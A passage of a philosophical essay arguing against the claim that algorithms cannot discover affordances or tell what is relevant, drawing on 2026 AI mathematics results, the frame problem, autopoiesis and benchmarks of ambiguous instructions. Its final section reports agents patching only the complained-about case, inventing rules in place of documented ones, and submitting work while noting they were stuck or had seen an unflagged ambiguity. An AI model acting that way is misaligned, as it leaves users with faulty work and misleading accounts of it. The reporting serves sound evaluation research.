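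Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm cannot discover properties that its original ontology did not at least implicitly include. How much this limits an algorithm depends on what "implicitly" covers. If it covers everything that could follow from the program together with any possible input, then no program can leave its ontology, but only by definition, and the ontology has room for uses that nobody has thought of. If it covers only what the designers and their data already contained, that would be a real limit, but it wouldn't apply to a robot that keeps sensing the world.

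There is also a confusion of levels. A weather program computes every number from earlier numbers by fixed rules, yet the forecast is a guess about tomorrow, and it is often wrong. A valid deduction from true premises can't be wrong. The arithmetic inside the computer is deductive, while the forecast it produces goes beyond the evidence, as any prediction does. In the same way, a neural network can guess that an unfamiliar object will break a coconut, try it and be mistaken. (Whether the brain also follows rules that a computer could carry out is a separate dispute.)

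Deductive reasoning can still lead to a discovery. Roli and colleagues say that all mathematical proofs have a deductive structure, yet they treat Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem as a series of insights. The theorem followed from the axioms long before Wiles was born, but that didn't make a proof easy to find. Similarly, the fact that a computer's output follows from its program and input doesn't show that the output is trivial.

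### Who decides what counts as success?

A defender of Roli and colleagues can accept all of this and point to the sensor that detects whether the coconut is open, because a person decided that an open coconut counts as success. The program that prints 20-word strings has no such test, so it cannot separate good ideas from gibberish. A system needs a goal and a criterion of success to recognise a use as useful, and Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm has no goals of its own.

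This is their best reply, and Jaeger now emphasizes it. The notes to an interview with him, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), attribute the difference between AI and living things to judgement about which problems are worth solving. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a longer defence of the position, argues that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what is relevant to them.

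The reply is correct that the criterion has to come from somewhere, but a criterion of success doesn't specify how to meet it. An engineer who programs a robot to open coconuts may never have thought about engine blocks. If the robot discovers that a corner of the block opens them, the engineer learns something. Agents in a simulated island world have also found a technique that their designers didn't know about. When a landlord tells a tenant to stop a leak and the tenant thinks of using the cork, we credit the tenant with the idea, even though the landlord set the goal. Engineers at work usually pursue assigned goals too, and we still count what they find as discoveries.

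So the fifth step of the argument fails as Roli and colleagues state it. An algorithm with a goal, a way to test success and access to the world can find affordances that its designers neither wrote down nor implied. The reply's remaining claim is about where goals come from. That claim rules out AGI only if general intelligence includes choosing one's own final goals, or if a system with nothing at stake cannot narrow its search to what matters.

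A recent standard for creative machines has similar requirements but doesn't require a machine to have wants. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, argues that a machine must do more than produce novel and useful output. It must also identify what is wrong with a situation, intervene, observe the consequences and use them to redraw the boundaries of the problem. Someone else can assign its goals. A robot that cracks one coconut by running through a list of movements would fall well short of this standard, while one that experiments to find out why the corner worked would come closer.

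### Mathematical discoveries of 2026

Roli and colleagues chose mathematics as a hard case for their view. It has strict rules, so if any creative work is algorithmic, mathematics should be. They quote the mathematician William Byers: "The creativity of mathematics does not come out of algorithmic thought." Mathematics is also a good test of finding rather than recognising, because a proof or counterexample is usually much easier to check than to find. In 2026 several AI systems solved well-known open problems.

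One of these was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better than that. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI (2026), for infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

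Erdős's grid rests on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries and so produce more pairs at the right distance. It then used existing theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that the tools had anything to do with points on a plane.

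People set the problem. Erdős posed it, and OpenAI's staff gave the model a collection of his problems to try. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Its announcement says that "people choose the problems that matter".

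Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Roli and colleagues could take this as support, because they allow that algorithms produce new combinations of existing elements. But the person under the leaking ceiling doesn't invent anything fundamentally new either. She uses a familiar object, a cork, for something corks are not meant for, and the model did the same with a piece of number theory. If the model's result counts as mere combination, her jury-rigging does too. The result was also useful beyond the original problem. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues later used similar techniques on another open problem, the sum-product conjecture.

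The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. It said that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the problem in July 2026, after Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested it to him. The result was a counterexample, a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

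Anyone who knows some calculus can check this in a few minutes, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Finding the counterexample was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao counts 1,299 equations that must all hold at once for a map of this degree, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He judged it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

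His post also offers one way to see why the example works. The product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one is a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different pairs produce the same cubic. This is the kind of shift in perspective that Roli and colleagues have in mind, and people published it after the machine had found the formulas. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current AI tends to give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". The formulas alone don't show whether the model used a similar picture to find them.

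A third result concerns search. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs exponential time, and many other results came to depend on this hypothesis. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, along with a computer-checked proof. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, but it was answering a question that Impagliazzo and Paturi had posed 27 years earlier.

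Such results can take an enormous amount of computing, but that amount is tiny compared with the spaces being searched. According to OpenAI figures reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours in September 2026. They produced some 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. That is roughly 10¹¹ pieces, whereas there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of only 20 words. The agents must have spent their time on a tiny, well-chosen part of the space.

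All these models run on ordinary computers, so they are algorithms in the sense that Roli and colleagues use. Either an algorithm can have mathematical insights, or people can get major mathematical discoveries from a system that has none. If the machines only imitate insight, as a defender of the argument might say, then insight is not necessary for the discoveries it was supposed to explain. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose open problem Claude Opus 4.6 solved in early 2026, saw no conflict between deduction and creativity. He called the result an advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

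The results are weaker evidence about the ceiling, because the mathematicians had stated their questions exactly and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. None of the three discoveries shows a machine deciding that a question was worth asking or working out what a good enough repair would be.

### How far people steer the search

People can contribute more than the problem. In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, and returned with a new lower bound instead of the proof he had asked for. Sumner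 contributed the topic and some persistence, while the model chose the mathematics, including a subgoal, the lesser result it pursued.

Anthropic's researchers gave more direction when they used Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in two cryptographic methods. In prompts quoted by Willison (2026), one researcher complained that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and others told the model not to change the targets and to look for something worth publishing. The researchers judged which results would matter, while the model found attacks they didn't know.

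### Tests with everyday objects

Objects such as corks and engine blocks are closer to the original argument than number theory is, and researchers have built tests around such objects. An early example is *MacGyver* (2024), a set of everyday problems for language models. In one, debris lies at the bottom of a deep pool, and the only tools available are a short skimmer, a pool noodle broken in half, leaky goggles and a pair of long tongs. *EscapeBench* (2024) put models into simulated escape rooms, where they had to explore to find unusual uses for tools.

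*Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023) describes a simulated agent that learned separately about tools that reach sideways and tools that reach upwards. When the reward moved to a place that required both, the agent combined the two properties and made a tool it had not used before. This fits the LEGO comparison well, since the designers had already defined both kinds of reach.

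A good test has to distinguish finding a use from associating words. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) has 20 questions in which the usual tool is missing. In one, the task is to hammer in a nail without a hammer, and the right choice is a saucepan. The wrong choices include a screwdriver, a saw and a chisel, which people associate with hammers but are poor at hammering. A model that relied only on which words occur together would tend to choose one of those tools.

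The largest recent test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It used GPT-5.2 to describe about 4,000 household objects, their parts, the properties of each part and some 157,000 possible uses. To create each problem, a program picked a use, such as prying something open with the tip of a key, wrote a situation that called for it, and added three to twelve other objects as distractions. The model under test saw every object with its parts and properties, and had to name the right object and part.

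Across ten models and about 14,000 tasks, the average model chose the right object 51% of the time, and both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. Objects had about seven parts each, so random guessing would get both right 1% to 4% of the time. The models did better than that, but not reliably. GPT-5.2 got both right 18% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-32B 26%, although GPT-5.2 explained its correct choices better. Every model did worse on rare uses than on common ones. We would expect this if models rely on uses they have read about, though people probably find rare uses harder too.

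The scores need some care because GPT-5.2 wrote the answer key, so every "new" use in the test was already on a list made by a language model. That list is some evidence that an algorithm can come up with odd uses for ordinary things, but a test built from it cannot show that a model can go beyond it. A model that proposes a good use missing from the key gets no credit. Qian and colleagues tried to limit this problem by discarding tasks with a better or equally good alternative. They also had another model compare the wrong answers with the official ones, and it preferred the official answer more than 95% of the time, though they had given it the official justification. None of the ten models tested produced the mathematical results of 2026.

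The study's most informative test required the models to ask about the objects one at a time. All eight models tested this way did worse, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8%. It typically answered after two or three turns. In the tasks where it got both the object and the part wrong, it had asked about the right object only 8% of the time. GPT-5.2 had itself written the uses it missed into the key, so it was able to represent them, and it missed them mostly because it stopped looking too soon.

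## Does telling what is relevant require having something at stake?

GPT-5.2 stopped asking about the household objects too soon, but a system that never stopped asking would do no better. Anyone who has to act in time must pick out the few facts that matter and ignore the rest. Roli and colleagues hold that only a creature with wants of its own can do this. Jaeger has since developed the idea into a theory of how living things tell what is relevant. The theory is meant to answer the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI.

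### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, described the problem in 1969. They wanted a program to prove from a list of facts that a plan would work. One plan was to look up somebody's number in the telephone book and dial it. The proof failed until they added the fact that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. One rule gives an object a new colour when somebody paints it, and another gives it a new position when somebody moves it. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule for each property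 that an action doesn't change, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

Researchers wanted to replace all these rules with one default, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. The default has exceptions, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its colour, and nobody has thought of them all. Classical logic can't express a default like this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Logicians have since developed systems in which a new fact can remove a conclusion, and the encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

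Philosophers use the same name for a wider problem. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, imagines a robot called R1 whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it pulls the wagon out of the room without working out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones when its time runs out.

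The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast searching doesn't solve it, because although a search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins matter. What matters also depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf is now bare.

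Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that rules about context would not help a program tell what is relevant. The program could recognise a context only by its relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already involved in the situation. *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, in Physics World, summarises his view that our practices make the world familiar before we theorise about it, and that no "frame of all frames" would let a robot respond to every situation.

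Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs that store their knowledge as explicit representations. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, says Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dreyfus never explains how familiarity with the world lets people work out what is relevant. Jaeger looks for the explanation in biology.

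### From staying alive to seeing what matters

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small worlds, where all the options and outcomes are specified, from large worlds, where they are not. Jaeger argues that every algorithm exists in a small world, because its code, the format of its data and the computer it runs on determine in advance what it can represent. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Before they can solve a problem, they have to give it a definite goal and a manageable set of options.

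In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Anna Riedl, Alex Djedovic, John Vervaeke and Denis Walsh call this step relevance realization and argue that rules of thumb can't replace it. A rule of thumb lets you ignore most of the information around you, but you can't choose the right rule until you notice what kind of situation you are in.

Their explanation of how organisms do this begins with self-production, or autopoiesis. A bacterium's metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. The proteins fold into working shapes only in a fluid whose composition the cell controls. The cell controls that composition by moving substances through its membrane, which is made of molecules its metabolism produced. Each process therefore depends on the others.

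All this takes energy. If the bacterium stops finding any, it can no longer replace its parts, and it dies. Jaeger and his co-authors call this condition precariousness, and they think it is the source of all motivation. A program has nothing comparable, because its owner can erase it, reload it from a stored copy and run it as well as before.

Because a bacterium can die, some things are good or bad for it. Jaeger and his co-authors think this gives it a goal, to stay alive, that nobody assigned and that requires no awareness. The goal makes some features of its surroundings relevant. Sugar and poison matter to the bacterium, but the colour of the dish doesn't. It can swim toward sugar and away from poison by changing how often it alters course. Jaeger and his co-authors count this as a simple prediction, since more sugar has usually meant more food. The prediction can be wrong, because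 there may be no food where the sugar trail ends.

Now suppose sugar and poison come from the same direction. The bacterium can't both feed and avoid harm. Either choice takes it somewhere with different opportunities and dangers, which affect what it needs to do next. This is the loop of goals, actions and affordances that Roli and colleagues described. *Naturalizing relevance realization* equates relevance realization with this loop, which also runs across generations through natural selection.

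### Can a program capture the loop?

Jaeger and his co-authors argue for several reasons that no program can fully capture this loop. One is that goals, actions and affordances exist only in relation to one another, so nobody can define any of them first. The biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr found the same difficulty inside the cell and called it the starting problem, because none of the cell's processes can begin until the others are running.

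Another reason is that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, just as nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. Relevant things also share no property that a program could look for. If a program searched for the right features to consider, it would need a set of options to search through, and choosing those options would require another search. Giving it several ready-made frames and a rule for switching between them would only produce one larger ready-made frame.

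Jaeger and his co-authors don't deny that computers can imitate parts of the process. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed that a well-known model of self-production can run in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a Turing machine can compute. Jaeger's group replies that the program only repeats a symbolic calculation, whereas a cell builds the physical parts that do the work.

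The starting problem is weaker than it looks. A bacterium doesn't solve it either, because it inherits a full set of working parts when its parent cell divides. Programmers can likewise start a simulation with all its parts in place. Mutual dependence also doesn't prevent calculation, since a computer can model fox and rabbit populations by repeatedly updating each from the other.

A more important question is whether a program that simulates telling what is relevant actually does it. A simulated adding machine really adds, but a simulated stomach digests no food. Telling what is relevant could be like adding or like digesting. If it requires only picking out the relevant fact from thousands, such as the fact that the bomb is on the wagon, then a program that does this reliably can tell what is relevant. If the explosion must also be bad for whoever picks out that fact, a program could pick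 it out and still not meet that condition.

The regress also ends somewhere in a bacterium, without any reasoning. Its receptors respond to certain chemicals because ancestors with those receptors survived. Jaeger and his co-authors call its responses evolved habits with very little flexibility, and say it can develop new predictive models only through natural selection. So an individual bacterium has a ready-made frame too, yet they credit it with relevance realization. If a bacterium can realize relevance with a frame supplied by evolution, they cannot disqualify a neural network merely because training supplied its frame. The difference would have to be the bacterium's stake in the outcome.

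### Is a borrowed goal enough?

Without a goal or something like one, it is hard to say what would make one fact more relevant than another. But the goal can come from somebody else. The robot with the teacup was given both its tasks, and different facts became relevant when the task changed, even though the robot had no stake in the tea or the cupboard.

Jaeger and his co-authors write that without desires "you cannot realize what is relevant for you". That is true if "for you" means "for your own good", but solving a problem usually requires knowing what is relevant to the problem. A vet who treats a horse for colic asks what the horse has eaten, although only the horse's life is in danger. A defender can answer that the vet is also a living creature who cares about her patients and her reputation. She is, but she knows to ask about the feed because of her training and her goal of curing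 the horse, not because she is alive or cares about these things.

Having something at stake does not guarantee that an agent can tell what is relevant, either. Dennett gave R1 only one task, "to fend for itself", and the bomb threatened its energy supply. R1 worked out that pulling the wagon would bring out the battery, but failed to infer that the bomb would come out too. Jaeger could object that R1's designers gave it the task, but a wish to survive that nobody had assigned would not have supplied the missing inference. People trying to escape a burning building sometimes push at doors that open inward, even though their lives are at stake.

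It is also unclear how the goal of staying alive leads to other human goals. Wiles did not need to prove Fermat's Last Theorem to survive, and a hunger striker risks death for a cause. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and regards human suicide as a curious exception. *Naturalizing relevance realization* acknowledges that nobody fully understands how the basic norm of staying alive connects to other norms. This gap matters for AGI because the human goals that most impress us are often ones a bacterium could not have.

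The link between stakes and relevance is more plausible when an instruction leaves things out. Someone who asks for tea doesn't mention the cup where Grandpa keeps his false teeth, or explain what to do if the curtains catch fire. The person making the tea notices these things because she cares about much more than tea, and nobody could write everything she cares about into the instruction. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whom Jaeger and his co-authors cite, argues that an algorithm can't genuinely care in this way. An engineer might answer that a robot needs to know what people care about and be trained to act on that knowledge, but doesn't need to care itself. We would need experiments to find out how well this works.

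### Relevance in language models

Language models pick out relevant information without needing to survive. If you give one a long email exchange and ask when the train leaves, it can often answer from the single sentence that gives the time. Most models do this with a mechanism called attention. As the network processes each piece of text, it gives the earlier pieces scores and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

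wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of piece i and wᵢ is its weight. With only two earlier pieces, scores of 3 and 0 become weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. The network then combines information from the earlier pieces in those proportions. It does this many times, both in parallel and in successive layers. Training adjusts how it calculates the scores.

Attention weights are only a rough guide to what the model uses, and models do overlook things. But attention avoids one form of Dreyfus's regress. He had in mind a program that first identifies the context and then looks up what is relevant in it. A language model does both in the same calculation, because the attention weights depend on the rest of the text.

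A defender of Jaeger's theory would say that the model's ability to tell what is relevant comes from people. People write so much about departure times because travellers don't want to miss their trains, and the model has learned from that writing. *Naturalizing relevance realization* allows that people and their tools may together form a larger agent, but holds that the agency always comes from a living member of that larger agent.

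The model probably does get its sense of relevance from the writing of people who had something at stake, but that doesn't mean it can't tell what is relevant. Children learn from their parents which mushrooms are dangerous, and they can use that knowledge without ever having been poisoned. A borrowed sense of relevance should be least reliable, though, in situations that nobody has written about.

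Machines can also learn what is relevant without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program from 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In doing so, it learned which features of a position matter for winning. But its designers supplied the goal, and chess is a small world, so AlphaZero doesn't show that this method works in a large one.

### Evolved goals and designed goals

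Jaeger writes that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". One could say the same of a bacterium, which never chose to swim toward sugar. Bacteria that swam toward sugar left more descendants, much as training strengthens the behaviour that gets a network a high score.

Unlike a robot's designer, evolution has no purposes to impose. Natural selection also tends to favour whatever keeps a bacterium alive, while a clean floor does nothing for a robot vacuum cleaner. But selection favours reproduction, so an organism's evolved goals don't always serve its own survival. A honeybee that stings a person to protect her colony, for example, usually dies.

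Suppose a laboratory builds a bacterium molecule by molecule and gives it receptors for crude oil, because a company wants to clean up a spill. The bacterium swims toward the oil, eats it, repairs itself and divides like any other bacterium. People designed its goals, yet on Jaeger's theory it is a real agent, because it produces itself. So the theory can rule out machines only because they don't produce themselves, not because people designed their goals. Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

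### A sharp line or a matter of degree?

Some researchers reject the sharp line between organisms and machines. *Naturalizing relevance realization* names the biologist Michael Levin and the roboticist Josh Bongard as leading examples. In the paper's account of their view, agency increases gradually as physical systems process information in more complex ways, and no fundamental boundary separates biology from computer engineering. Jaeger and his co-authors object that this view confuses a computer model of a process with the process itself.

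One can believe that agency comes in degrees without believing that everything is a computer. Viruses reproduce and evolve, but they rely on the cells they infect to make their parts. Even self-production can fail by degrees. Jaeger and his co-authors mention Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran's simple model of a metabolism, which has a zone between life and death where the system is dying but will last a while longer. If some features of life can exist without the others, an engineer may be able to build just those into a machine.

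A blog reviewer of *Naturalizing relevance realization* thinks the paper defines computation too narrowly, and suggests that life is a form of hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond the power of any Turing machine. Ordinary computers can't do this, so the suggestion would not help anyone who wants to build AGI on them. The criticism of the definition is also partly wrong, because Jaeger's definition of an algorithm already allows steps that run in parallel or depend on chance.

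Machines that regulate their own condition are a more direct challenge. Suppose an engineer gives a robot a target charge of 80% and a target temperature of 30°C. Its distance from a healthy state is

D = |charge − 80| + |temperature − 30|

and its reward for each action is the amount by which D falls. At 50% charge and 30°C, D is 30. Charging to 70% lowers D to 10 and earns a reward of 20. At 80% charge and 45°C, plugging itself in earns nothing, but cooling to 35°C in the shade earns 10. A robot that learned from this reward would come to treat sockets as important when its battery is low and shade as important when it is hot. What is relevant would depend on its internal state, as it does for the bacterium.

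Jaeger and his co-authors would call this mimicry. They describe the rewards in reinforcement learning as metaphorical because someone outside the system sets the target. Here the engineer chose the formula, and the robot doesn't make its own motors or sensors. Jaeger says an algorithm could escape this limit only by generating its own hardware according to its own goals. He thinks that would require much more adaptable materials and a computer without today's separation between hardware and software. He doesn't expect either soon.

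### How could anyone tell?

If real agency means self-production, we can check for it by looking at how a system is built. The robot plainly lacks it, however well it behaves. But the claim that AGI is impossible is also about what machines can do. If a machine without self-production could handle every situation a person can, calling it a mimic would describe how it works without identifying anything it can't do.

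Jaeger predicts that algorithms "cannot compete with us" when a situation demands choosing one's own goals, using common sense, dealing with ambiguous or misleading information, or changing one's frame of reference. Researchers can test this by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar problems, except for the claim about goals, where the dispute is partly over what counts as choosing. If the machines did as well as the people, that would show that solving such problems doesn't require a stake in survival. Failure would be harder to interpret, because poor training, too little memory or a bad camera could also explain it.

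A fairer test of the theory would compare two robots with the same body, learning method and amount of practice. One would have to find its own power and replace its own worn parts or stop working for good, while the other would get power and repairs from its engineers. Both would then face problems new to them and their designers. If stakes help a system tell what is relevant, the robot that maintains itself should do better, even on problems unrelated to power or repairs. If both did equally well, that would be evidence that having a stake doesn't affect this ability, at least in machines of that kind. Today's robots can't make their own parts, so for now an experimenter could test only a limited kind of self-maintenance. Jaeger could still say that neither robot had anything truly at stake.

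## How do AI systems handle ambiguous requests and other points of view?

In 2026 several groups tested how language models handle ambiguous information, one of the areas where Jaeger expects algorithms to do worse than people. They took tasks that models with harnesses could already do and removed part of the instructions or made it vague. The models then failed far more often, even when they could have asked for the missing information.

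*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an AI agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the shop's records show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually paid and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge those customers twice.

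The agent needs four skills to do the job well. It has to notice that the instruction doesn't cover orders the customer has already paid for. It has to infer from the records that each order should be charged exactly once. It has to ask about things that aren't in the records, such as whether the owner wants to refund the people who paid twice last week. Until it gets an answer, it has to act safely, for example by testing its code on copies of old orders without charging real bank cards. A single success rate combines these skills, and the experiments differ in which ones they isolate.

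### Inferring what the user needs

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like the one about the shop, 40 in software and 24 in research. Each has five requirements, and an agent can work out all five from the project's code, its records or a test run. The short instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

The eight strongest models passed between 61% and 83% of the tasks on their first submission with complete instructions, and between 3% and 28% with the short instruction. A task counts as passed only if all five requirements are met, which makes the fall look steeper than it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64% of tasks passed to 11%, while the share of individual requirements it met fell from 89% to 49%.

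After a failed submission, another model playing the owner complained about a consequence, such as a customer who had paid twice, and the agent could try again. After four submissions, the best model had passed 63% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 30%. The agents often repaired the case in the complaint without fixing the underlying fault. The eight models fixed 37% to 59% of problems by the next submission after the owner raised them, but at most 18% of problems the owner had not yet raised.

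Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed attempts and blamed 72 on mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent made up a rule in place of one that the project documented. In 21, the agent's own test run printed the error, but the agent never fixed it. In another 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Unlike GPT-5.2 with the household objects, many of these agents had searched enough but didn't use what they found.

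AI agents cannot always infer what a user leaves out of a request. In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the users' first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later, but the rest had to come from the user.

### Noticing that something is missing

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) deliberately made it impossible to infer what the user wants. They started with 51 tasks in which a program learns to predict one column of a table from the others. In one, about bicycle hire, the original instruction was to predict the column "count". They renamed that column "val_1", added an invented column called "val_2" that was about as easy to predict, and changed the instruction to "predict value". Nothing in the data shows which column the user means,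 so the only good response is to say so or ask.

Five models predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. A coin toss would be wrong about half the time, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well the models reason. It matters more that their final answers told the user about the choice in at most 4% of runs, even though some of their working notes mentioned it. In those cases the model had noticed the ambiguity and proceeded anyway. Nobody had invited the models to ask questions in this part of the experiment, which may partly explain why they rarely raised the issue.

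When Stoisser and colleagues let the models ask one question before starting, the share of runs with the right column rose from 26–55% to 71–96%. Whether a model asked depended heavily on the prompt. With a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to ideal, asking a question on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones.

The same cautious prompt worked badly on another 61 tasks, whose instructions no longer included how the user would score the predictions. GPT-5.4 never asked about the scoring, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of cases. A more permissive prompt produced more questions about the ambiguous tasks but also many about clear ones. On the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style.

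### How much asking recovers

Two experiments gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions in the middle of a long job. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing tests by removing information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. For example, "Book a reasonable flight" is missing a constraint, the budget.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks and designed the tasks so that guessing would fail. An agent usually discovers these gaps only after it starts work. For example, a question about "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database looks clear until the agent finds that the database doesn't define how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and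 11% when it had only the task description.

In both experiments, a model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Tasks and model | Complete instructions | Gaps, no questions | Gaps, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues: using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Pu and colleagues: repairing software, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues: repairing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
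| Trinh and colleagues: database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 5% or less | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues: repairing software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 5% or less | 9% |

Pu and colleagues chose many tasks that agents in trial runs had always failed without the missing information, so the size of the first drop partly reflects that choice. The recovery is stronger evidence, with Claude Opus 4.5 regaining 31 of the 53 points it had lost. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and recovered completely, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing.

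The results from Trinh and colleagues look much worse, partly because an agent must fill every gap to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps, independently, it would fill all four in only about 14% of attempts. They also score the questions themselves, with

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of gaps that the agent's questions fill and P is the share of its questions that hit a gap. An agent that fills four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has R = 0.8 and P = 0.08, so F is only about 0.15. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.58 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. More than half of GPT-5.4's questions hit a gap, but it filled only 23% of the gaps because it asked so few. Claude Opus 4.6 had a different weakness. In 45% of one class of its failures, its reasoning stated that it was stuck, and it submitted the work anyway.

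An answer can also come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues, switched off the agents' tool for asking questions, and supplied the missing information at set points during each task. On short jobs with software tools, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through passed 78% of the tasks, almost as many as agents that knew it from the start (80%). Agents that learned it 30% of the way through passed 50%, and those that learned it 70% of the way through did no better than agents that never learned it (about 40%). Learning which file or data source to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

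Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support a general rule that an answer in the second half of a job does more harm than no answer, although they conclude that it does. On software repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through passed 71% of the tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Many of the groups are also small. The one for goals on short jobs has only 18 combinations of task and model.

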